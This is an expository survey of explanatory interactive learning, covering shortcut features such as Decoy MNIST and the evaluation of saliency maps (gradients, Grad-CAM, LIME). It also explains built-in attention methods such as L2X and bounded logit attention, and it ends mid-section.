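# Post-hoc and built-in explanations for correcting models with user feedback

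## How a user corrects a model through its explanations

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person reviews a machine-learning model's predictions and the explanations for them, and corrects errors in either. A training procedure then revises the model to fit the corrections. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph or an email to one of several categories. The explanation is usually a map of the input that gives high scores to the pixels or words that supposedly mattered to the prediction. Ordinary training lets a person correct only the label, while XIL also lets them correct the model when it predicts the right label for the wrong reason.

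### Why correct labels are not enough

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset that isolates this kind of case. They added a grey square of 4×4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images the shade of the square reveals the digit, because its brightness is 255 − 25*y* for digit *y*. Every 3, for example, has a square of brightness 180. In the test images the shade is random. Their small neural network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on the plain digits, but 99.6% in training and 55% in testing on the altered version, Decoy MNIST. In one of their examples, the network classified a 7 as a 3 because of the square.

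The square is a *shortcut*: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A user who tries to remove it by correcting labels has nothing to correct, because every training image already has the right label and the network already predicts nearly all of them. Standard training lowers the cross-entropy, which for each image is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. For a training 7 that the network classifies as a 7 with near certainty, the cross-entropy is already close to zero, and confirming the label doesn't change it. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that feedback on labels can correct a model only where its prediction is wrong.

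Images with randomly shaded squares would help, because the shading would not predict their labels. But the user would need to have such images, and would have no reason to look for them when training accuracy is 99.6%. Holding back some of the training data as a check does not help either. Ross and colleagues warn that accuracy on held-back data is a poor guide when those data contain the same shortcut.

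The same paper introduces a toy dataset in which two rules fit every label, so the labels cannot show which rule a model should use. Each image is a 5×5 grid of coloured pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the other class, neither condition holds. The network learned the corner rule each time it was retrained from a new random start.

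Real records can have this structure too. Ross and colleagues cite a model for prioritising the care of pneumonia patients that learned to treat asthma as a sign of *lower* risk. Patients with asthma are at greater risk, but the hospitals had given them better care, and the outcomes in the data reflected that care. A doctor who checked those outcomes one by one would have found no errors.

### The loop of explaining and correcting

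Friedrich and colleagues describe XIL methods as variants of one four-step loop: Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise. Before the loop starts, ordinary training fits a model to the available annotated examples. An annotation here covers both the label and the explanation, so a digit image with a correct label still counts as unannotated until someone has checked the explanation.

*Select* picks an example from the unannotated pool. Friedrich and colleagues picked examples at random in their experiments. Active learning, the older practice of asking people to label the most informative examples, tends to pick those on which the model is least certain. This is poorly suited to finding shortcuts, since a network is likely to be most certain where the shortcut works. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues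 (2026) sampled photographs on which their classifier was uncertain and, separately, photographs that it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence.

*Explain* produces the prediction and an explanation of it. For an image of a 7 from the Decoy MNIST training set, the user might see the prediction "7" and a map with its highest scores in one corner.

In the *Obtain* step, the system collects the user's response. Teso and Kersting (2018) distinguish three situations in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label, as in active learning. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user corrects the explanation. Active learning had no way to handle this third case. For image models, the correction is usually a *feedback mask*, which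 marks the parts of the input that should, or should not, count towards the prediction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the mask is a list of 784 zeros and ones, with ones for the 16 pixels of the square.

A mask can also mark the digit's strokes as the part that *should* count. Friedrich and colleagues think people generally find it easier to name a wrong reason than a right one, partly because the relevant region of an image tends to be much smaller than the rest. But a mask that marks the square as a wrong reason rules out only the square, and the network can still pick up some other irrelevant feature.

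The *Revise* step uses the correction to change the model. One method adds an explanation loss to the training objective to penalize disagreement between the explanation and the mask, as in the "right for the right reasons" loss of Ross and colleagues. Another method, used in Teso and Kersting's algorithm CAIPI, adds counterexamples to the training data, which are copies of the image with the irrelevant part altered and the label kept. The loop then returns to Select, until it reaches the limit on interactions or the model is good enough.

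Many experiments on this loop use *simulated feedback*, which researchers take from existing annotations, instead of feedback from a live user. Satriani and colleagues, for example, used ready-made outlines of the people in their photographs as masks and treated everything outside the outlines as irrelevant.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, observed that users of a spam filter can tell it that it made a mistake but not why. They proposed a two-way exchange in which the program shows the reasons for its decision and the user marks where the reasoning went wrong. Their prototype sorted segments of research transcripts into categories and let users highlight the words, phrases or punctuation that should affect the decision. A later prototype, EluciDebug, sorted emails into folders, showed the words behind each decision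 and let users adjust their importance. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, found that EluciDebug raised participants' understanding of the system by 52%, and that participants corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as those using a conventional system.

Both prototypes used forms of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies together one probability per word. This made them easy to explain and correct, because the user saw the same weights the classifier used in its calculation, and changing a weight changed the prediction.

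Most later systems gave this up to use more powerful models. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, list fifteen systems for correcting language models through explanations, and in nine of them a separate procedure generates the explanation. An early example they describe, from 2016, uses LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input. Crowdworkers read LIME explanations of ten predictions and named the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds. Teso and Kersting then proposed explanatory interactive learning as a general framework in 2018, with a conference paper in 2019. They designed CAIPI to work with any classifier and any method of explaining single predictions.

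### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

A user can distinguish a built-in explanation from a post-hoc one by editing the explanation by hand, while keeping the input and the model's parameters fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes.

A *post-hoc* explanation fails this test because a separate procedure computes it from an already trained model, and it plays no part in the prediction. The usual example is a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it supposedly mattered. If a user erases the bright corner from the saliency map of a decoy digit, the network's prediction doesn't change.

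A *built-in* (or intrinsic) explanation passes. The model produces it as a step of its own computation, and the prediction depends on the result. The word weights of naive Bayes are built in. So is an *attention map* in the sense that matters here: a set of weights that the model itself assigns to parts of its input or features before it predicts. (Usage varies, and some papers call any heat map over an image an attention map, saliency maps included.)

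Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) carried out this test in *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*. Their network computes a 14×14 attention map, weights its features by that map, and classifies the image from the weighted features. For a picture of a Dalmatian with a football, the map highlighted the ball and the network classified the image as "Soccer ball". When the researchers moved the highlight to the dog by hand, the classification changed to "Dalmatian". They repeated this on 1,000 photographs that the network had misclassified, and the edits corrected about one in six, reducing the error rate from 100% to 83.2%. This shows that the prediction depends on the map, but also on a good deal else.

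An explanation counts as built in if it becomes part of the model that makes the prediction, even if developers add it after training. For example, Satriani and colleagues used a module called Bounded Logit Attention, which selects among the features in a network's last convolutional layer. Developers can train it along with the network or attach it afterwards, and it counts as built in either way.

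### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two senses. *Faithfulness* is how well it shows what the prediction depended on, and *plausibility* is how well it agrees with what a person would point to. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two, and argue that an explanation can easily have one without the other.

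Ross and colleagues computed a saliency map for the Decoy MNIST 7 that the network classified as a 3, using the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. The map highlighted the square in the corner. It is faithful, because the square caused the error, but implausible, because nobody recognises a digit by a grey patch beside it. The implausibility is useful because it lets the user see that something is wrong.

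The opposite case comes from Friedrich and colleagues, who trained a network on the same kind of data and saw its test accuracy fall to 78.9%, against 98.8% without the squares. They explained its predictions with several methods. One was Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse saliency map from a network's last convolutional layer. In the example they print, the Grad-CAM map shows no sign of the square. A user looking for a bad reason in the corner would find none and would pass the network as sound. (Grad-CAM does not always miss the square. Averaged over the test images, it marked about 39% of the square's area.)

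Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who relies on a predicted risk of reoffending because the stated reasons look sensible. They also hold that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. This matters for XIL because the feedback mask is a human judgement. Training a model until its map agrees with the mask makes the map more plausible more or less by construction, but the model may still use the square. Ross and colleagues openly state the assumption that, if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should change that behaviour.

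Built-in explanations may not satisfy this condition automatically. Satriani and colleagues describe such methods as faithful by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat that as a claim to verify like any other, and their caution seems right. The test by hand shows that the prediction depends on the map, but the prediction may also depend on things the map doesn't show.

Nobody can directly check whether the map matches the model's reasons, because those reasons can't be observed. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the parts of the input that the map ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models, so validation remains an open problem. Artificial shortcuts like the grey square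 are popular partly for this reason, since the experimenter adds the square and can measure what happens when its shade changes.

### What a user needs from an explanation

Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, say that explanations contribute understanding and control to this kind of training. Control can be split in two, because a user can state a correction clearly without it changing the model. The user therefore needs to notice the error, express the correction, and have the correction change the model.

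Whether a user notices a shortcut depends on how faithful the explanations are, and they may need to be highly faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) had participants predict an AI system's decisions from explanations that were 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% correct. Over 20 practice trials with feedback after each, only the group with fully correct explanations rose above chance, by the seventh trial. This analysis was exploratory, and predicting decisions is a different task from spotting a shortcut, but both require a person to work out from the explanations what the system relies on.

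The corrections a user can express depend on the form of the explanation. A mask can mark a location, which is enough for Decoy MNIST because the square and the digit occupy different pixels. But a user can't use a mask to convey that the model relies on the right object for the wrong reason. For example, the outlines in the study by Satriani and colleagues include people's clothes, so they wouldn't correct a classifier that infers gender from a coat. Individual pixels are also hard for a person to judge, as Ross and colleagues concede. Words are easier, which may be one reason the early work dealt with text.

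The designs differ in how many predictions an edit changes. In EluciDebug, a new word weight applied to every later email. In the network of Mitsuhara and colleagues, a hand-edited map changes the answer for only one photograph, because the network's parameters stay the same and produce a new map for the next one. The researchers therefore then retrained the network on the edited maps. An edit to a saliency map changes no prediction until a training procedure uses it, and that procedure could in principle darken the corner of the map while the network keeps using the square. Users may stop making corrections if they see no effect. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle always to honour feedback, citing a study of self-programming thermostats whose owners gave up correcting them when the corrections seemed to do nothing.

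## Saliency maps computed after training and the errors they reveal

Post-hoc methods compute their scores in different ways, so the choice of method affects which errors a user can notice. Research on correcting models repeatedly uses three of them: input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME.

### Input gradients

An image classifier computes a score *S* for each class from the pixel values *x*. The input gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, measures for each pixel how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Software computes it by running the image through the network, picking a class (usually the predicted one) and propagating derivatives back through the layers to the pixels. The saliency map usually shows absolute values, so a small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot, up or down.

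The gradient of a linear model *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is (*w*₁, *w*₂) at every input, but a deep network's gradient describes the network only near one image. If the network gives a class a probability so close to 1 that small changes to the image barely affect it, the gradient can be close to zero even at pixels the prediction depended on. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, which makes the map less speckled.

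### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, and its cells record where in the image the pattern occurs. For a class with score S, Grad-CAM gives each channel Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over the channel's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

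It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Finally, it stretches the small grid to the size of the image.

Suppose the grid is 2×2 and there are two channels. Channel one has a 4 in the top-left cell and a weight of 0.5. Channel two has a 2 in the bottom-right cell and a weight of −1. All the other cells are zero.

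| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel one × 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel two × −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Map after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-right cell counted against the class as strongly as the top-left cell counted for it, but on the map it looks the same as the two empty cells. If the class is "dog", the top-left cell might contain the dog's head, and the bottom-right cell a watermark that the network associates with cats. The user would see a highlighted head and approve. A map for "cat" might show the watermark, but only if the user thinks to request that map.

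Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. ResNet-50, a common image network, reduces a 224×224-pixel photograph to a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels.

### LIME

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts those outputs from what each copy leaves out. For a photograph, it divides the image into segments and hides random subsets of them. For a text, it hides random words. If f is the classifier, g the simple model and x′ an altered copy, LIME chooses the g that minimises

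Σ π(x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If hiding the segment with the grey square lowers the probability of "7" by about 0.6 regardless of which other segments are hidden, that segment gets a coefficient of about 0.6. LIME scores only whole segments, so a hospital tag and part of a bone in the same segment share one score.

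### Maps that stay the same when the model changes

A saliency map can look convincing and contain almost no information about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The other compares the maps of a normal network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't help anyone debug the network.

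Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps stayed the same even when every layer was random, and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed scores stopped correlating with the originals almost at once.

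*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomised. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that other factors can confound the comparison, and reports that guided and ordinary backpropagation did equally well on tasks designed to avoid this. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, Grad-CAM maps respond to the network's weights, but in one such map Friedrich and colleagues found no sign of the grey square that was misleading the network.

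### Four kinds of bug

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests whether saliency maps expose four bugs added to image classifiers. Its main comparison covers fifteen methods, including input gradients and LIME but not Grad-CAM.

The maps did expose a shortcut. The researchers pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests as "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it used the background. They scored each map by its structural similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the background. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. Input gradients scored 0.62 and LIME 0.59, while a random map would score almost zero. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. However, all fifteen methods reached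 at least 0.78 against a more lenient target, which weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background.

Mislabelled training images were much harder to spot. The researchers swapped 10% of the labels, then compared the maps for the mislabelled images with the maps from a network trained on the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, probably because the map of a dog highlights much the same pixels whether the training label was "dog" or "bird".

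One study repeated the 2018 randomisation test on another network to imitate an accidental loss of trained weights. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again gave nearly the same maps when the upper layers were random, so their maps would not reveal this bug.

The remaining bug was a mismatch between the network and its inputs. The researchers explained pictures of clothes using a network trained on clothes and another trained on handwritten digits. The two gradient maps looked fairly similar, with a similarity score of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had essentially no correlation. People look at the maps rather than the rankings, so they could easily miss the mismatch.

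### How users judged the faulty classifiers

The same study recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most with some experience of machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the classifier's predicted breeds and saliency maps. They then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The table shows some of the median ratings.

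| Classifier | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with a background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained on random labels, one with a randomised top layer, and one applied to breeds it had never seen. But they did so mainly because the predictions were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

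The shortcut is the more interesting case for XIL because the photographs had the same backgrounds as in training, so the predicted breeds presumably revealed little about it. Most participants reported that the map didn't highlight the part they expected, but their ratings still varied widely, and some recommended the classifier. The study had no group that judged the classifiers without maps, so its results don't measure how much the maps helped. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people may have relied on the predictions because they know dogs, and might behave differently when they can't check the labels themselves.

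### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when the user, unlike the researchers in the bamboo-forest experiment, doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each case a shortcut marked one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time.

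On hand X-rays with the tag, the gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the blurred background, the similarity was 0.21, and the other methods did no better. A blur changes the look of a large area without adding an object, so it is unclear what a user could recognise in such a map anyway.

A saliency map can't highlight the tag on X-rays that don't have one. The gradient maps of the tag-reliant network still differed from those of a normal network, with a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak on the paper's scale. But in practice, a user has only one network and can't make this comparison.

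The maps also gave false alarms. When the researchers showed tagged X-rays to networks that ignored the tag, the gradient maps still had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal tag map, not far below the 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag. Guided Backpropagation found the tag best, at 0.81, but also scored 0.61 on networks that ignored it. This fits its resemblance to an edge detector, since a tag has sharp edges. A user who trusts such a map may try to correct a fault that the network doesn't have.

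The paper also reports a study in which researchers warned some of the 200 participants about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw no explanations gave the shortcut-reliant classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps the median was 3, with or without the warning, so the maps seem to have made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only for participants who received the warning and saw scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as "tag".

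Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps often contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained a classifier to judge from a single integrated-gradients map which kind of network had produced it. On new networks, this detector was right 72–83% of the time for one dataset of simple shapes and 99–100% for another. In the second dataset, it did about as well on images from unrelated classes that didn't contain the shortcut, where a person would see no obvious sign of it. However, the detector had learned from labelled examples of the same shortcut it had to detect, so it doesn't help a user who suspects nothing.

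### Planted shortcuts in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) plant shortcuts in text so that they know which words a saliency map should highlight. They insert invented words that don't occur in the dataset into copies of real examples and label each copy according to its shortcut. The copies make the dataset 20% larger. They train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, then test both on new examples that all contain the shortcut. As expected, models trained on the mixed data always scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The inserted words must therefore determine the first model's predictions, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

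The experiments used three types of shortcut: a single word that determines the label, a word that does so only when a second word is also present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting only the top word for the first type and the top two for the others. The table gives the results on short film-review sentences for BERT, a pretrained transformer, and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

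| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of vector) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

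The plain gradient is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds on average only one of the two words in a two-word shortcut. A user who saw only one of them highlighted might tell the model to ignore that word, without realising that it matters only in combination with the other.

Small choices within a method also affect its precision. The gradient for a word is a vector, which the method has to reduce to one number. Taking the vector's length gave a precision of 0.99 for BERT's single-word shortcut, but averaging its entries gave only about 0.42, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. For LIME on long film reviews, cutting the number of altered copies from 3,000 to 100 lowered the precision for BERT's ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.44. These figures come from single training runs on models that are now old, so the ranking of methods may not hold for newer ones.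 The protocol should still work, since anyone can plant a shortcut in their own data and see which method finds it.

Looking at many maps together can reveal patterns that are easy to miss in one. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, took 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative and grouped them by their highest-scoring words. The top terms in one of the five groups were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Of the reviews in this group, 98% contained a numerical rating, such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. The group contained half of all the reviews with numerical ratings. Other researchers had already found this shortcut by reading reviews, but the grouping recovered it without anyone specifying it.

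### Features that the model never learned to use

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, define *explanatory inversion* as the degree to which an explanation derives from the model's output instead of from how the inputs led to it. They tested LIME, integrated gradients and two other methods by training models on clean data and adding a feature that gave away the label only at test time. For example, a small network learned to distinguish circles from squares, then received test images in which every square had a bright pixel in the top-left corner. Several methods highlighted the pixel, which was a false alarm because the network can't have learned that it means "square".

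Tan and colleagues measure the effect with an inversion score, √((*R*² + (1 − *F*)²)/2), where zero is best. *R* is how closely changes in the feature scores track changes in the output, and *F* is how well the feature scores match the effect of altering each feature. Adding the bright pixel raised the inversion score from 53.8% to 62.1% for LIME and from 44.0% to 54.4% for integrated gradients. In a text classifier, adding an irrelevant word raised LIME's inversion score by only half a percentage point. The paper's remedy, which shrinks feature scores that fluctuate under small changes to the input, reduced the average rise by 1.8 percentage points.

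The inversion score is hard to interpret because a faithful explanation should also change when the output changes, and the paper treats a high *R* as a good sign in one place and a bad sign in others. A bright pixel that was absent from the training data might also affect a network's output, and a map that highlights it would then be correct. But both this result and the false alarms on X-rays suggest that a highlighted feature need not be one the model learned to rely on.

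### Which errors a user can notice

Of a model's errors, users are most likely to notice shortcuts that occupy their own part of the input, such as a tag, a background or an odd word. Even then, as Adebayo and colleagues advised in 2022, the user needs a map of an input that contains the shortcut, computed for the class that the shortcut indicates. Such an input is easy to find in Decoy MNIST, where every image has a grey square. But if only one X-ray in twenty has a tag, a user who reviews twenty random X-rays has a 36% chance of seeing no tag. Grouping maps, as Ebert and colleagues did, makes it practical to cover far more examples.

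Saliency maps show little or no trace of a blurred background, a mislabelled training image or evidence that Grad-CAM has set to zero, so inspecting the maps more carefully won't help much with these problems. Maps can also highlight features that don't affect the model's predictions, so a user who sees a suspicious tag should remove it from several images and check whether the predictions change before correcting anything. If they stay the same, there is probably nothing to correct.

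## Attention trained to serve as the explanation

Developers can train a network to produce an attention map as part of making its prediction, instead of computing a saliency map afterwards. The network learns from ordinary class labels both to weight the parts of an image and to predict from them, because weighting the parts better improves its predictions. Nobody has to mark the important parts of the images.

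A clear explanation sorts the parts into used and unused. This is hard to train with gradient descent, the usual training procedure, because it works by making small adjustments, and a patch that is either used or unused can't be adjusted slightly. A common solution is to train with smooth weights and convert them to yes-or-no choices afterwards.

### Learning to explain

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of this kind called L2X. One network, the selector, takes the whole input and scores its features, such as words or image patches. A second network, the predictor, receives only the *k* highest-scoring features, with the rest set to zero, and predicts the output from them. The user chooses *k*. Training adjusts both networks to raise the log-probability of the right output. Up to a constant, the average of this log-probability is a lower bound on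 the mutual information between the selected features and the output, which is the amount by which the features reduce uncertainty about the output.

During training, L2X adds random noise to the scores and applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. It does this *k* times and keeps the largest weight each feature received. After training, it drops the noise and selects the *k* features with the highest scores.

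Chen and colleagues applied L2X to finished models, so their explanations were post-hoc and the predictor learned to reproduce the model's outputs. For a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, they divided each image into 49 patches and used L2X to select four. Given only those four patches, the model produced its original answer for 95.8% of the images. For film reviews, crowdworkers who saw only ten words selected by L2X matched the model's prediction 84.4% of the time.

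However, the choice of features can encode the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to recognise all ten digits from a single pixel, and it reached 96.0% accuracy. The selector, which receives the whole image, had in effect classified the digit and picked a pixel whose position encoded the result, and the predictor had learned this code. They then trained a separate predictor on images with random pixels hidden, so that it couldn't learn the code. Given the pixels L2X selected, this predictor was only 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing. Their method, REAL-X, pairs the selector with a predictor trained on random selections. It reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the separate one.

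Jethani and colleagues also showed that L2X can omit a feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. In three artificial datasets, one feature decided which of two rules set the label. L2X selected that feature for 24% to 62% of the examples, while REAL-X selected it for all of them. A user who looked at the L2X selections would often have no chance to correct how the model uses that feature.

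### How bounded logit attention works

In *Bounded logit attention*, Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021) moved the selection from the input image to the network's last convolutional layer, the same layer that Grad-CAM uses. In their network, this layer outputs a 7×7 grid for a 224×224 photograph. Each of the *n* = 49 cells holds a feature vector *f*ᵢ, a list of numbers describing what the network detected around that place. An ordinary classifier averages the 49 vectors and passes the average to a final layer, called the head, which predicts the class. Bounded logit attention (BLA) changes the average so that only some cells count.

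During training, it does this in five steps:

1. It scores each cell by multiplying the feature vector by learned weights *u*, which are the same for every cell: *g*ᵢ = *u*·*f*ᵢ.
2. It replaces every positive score with zero: ℓᵢ = min(*g*ᵢ, 0). The results are the "bounded logits" of the name, a logit being a number that goes into a softmax.
3. It applies a softmax, *q*ᵢ = exp(θℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θℓⱼ), where θ is a fixed multiplier.
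4. In one version, it discards cells whose weight is not above a threshold, by default 1/*n*, which is what each cell would get if all were equal.
5. It adds up the weighted vectors, *v* = Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, and passes *v* to the head.

After training, a *hard mask* replaces the weights. The mask is 1 for cells whose score was zero or more (ℓᵢ = 0) and 0 for the others. The head then receives the plain average of the kept cells, and the user sees the mask as a highlighted area on the photograph.

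Take a grid of only four cells, with θ = 1:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| After min(*x*, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.365 | 0.049 |
| Above 1/4? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Hard mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the final average | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Without the bound, the softmax weights would be about 0.61, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.03. Cell 1 would dominate, and no obvious cutoff would separate used cells from unused ones. With the bound, all cells that score zero or more get equal weights, as they do under the hard mask, so switching to the mask changes less.

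The bound also lets the size of the explanation vary. A dog that fills the photograph might take up thirty cells and a distant bird only two. L2X has to select *k* patches in both cases, so it either cuts off part of the dog or adds background to the bird.

Training doesn't match the hard mask exactly. The experiments used θ = 0.1, which brings the four weights much closer together, to 0.265, 0.252, 0.265 and 0.217. Cell 2 now passes the threshold of 1/4 and contributes during training, but the hard mask still drops it. The printed formula for the threshold version also leaves out the weights *q*ᵢ and adds up the surviving vectors. As printed, it would give *u* no gradient, so the actual program presumably keeps the weights.

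### What the mask costs in accuracy

Baumhauer and colleagues first repeated the test with 3s and 8s. Over 20 runs, BLA averaged 99.3% accuracy and the same network without it 99.4%, not a significant difference. They compare this with the 95.8% for L2X, but the two methods hide different amounts of the image. L2X passes on only four patches of 4×4 pixels. In the BLA network, each cell comes after three convolutions and two pooling steps, and a cell near the centre can draw on the entire digit, so keeping a few such cells is a much weaker restriction.

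L2X did badly on larger images. On photographs of cats and dogs, with eight patches to select, it reached 96% accuracy with smooth weights but 50%, the same as guessing, with hard selection. Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that L2X is hard to scale to deep networks, though the result comes from a single set-up with three passes through the training data.

Baumhauer and colleagues also applied L2X's selection method to the last convolutional layer to test whether BLA's advantage comes only from selecting features instead of pixels. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over 20 runs with hard selection. They republished the comparison in a 2022 workshop version.

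| Dataset | No selection | L2X on features | BLA | BLA with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.12 | 97.67 | 99.02 | 99.05 |
| 120 dog breeds | 83.57 | 77.30 | 82.34 | 82.69 |
| 200 bird species | 67.94 | 64.51 | 67.22 | 68.01 |

BLA's accuracy stays within about a percentage point of the ordinary classifier's, while L2X loses up to six points. The predicted probabilities worsen more than the accuracy. On dog breeds, the cross-entropy rises from 0.53 without selection to 1.13 for BLA with the threshold. The geometric mean probability of the right breed therefore falls from 0.59 to 0.32, a difference that a user who relies on the model's stated confidence would notice.

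On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy was 46.9% without selection, 45.8% with BLA and 52.5% with the threshold version. Each result comes from a single, short training run, so the threshold version's improvement may not last with longer training. The experiment does show that the method runs at that scale.

### Two variants that did not work

BLA scores each cell from its own feature vector. The cells interact only through the softmax, where a larger weight for one means smaller weights for the rest. Baumhauer and colleagues also tried versions of the module with more context and with less.

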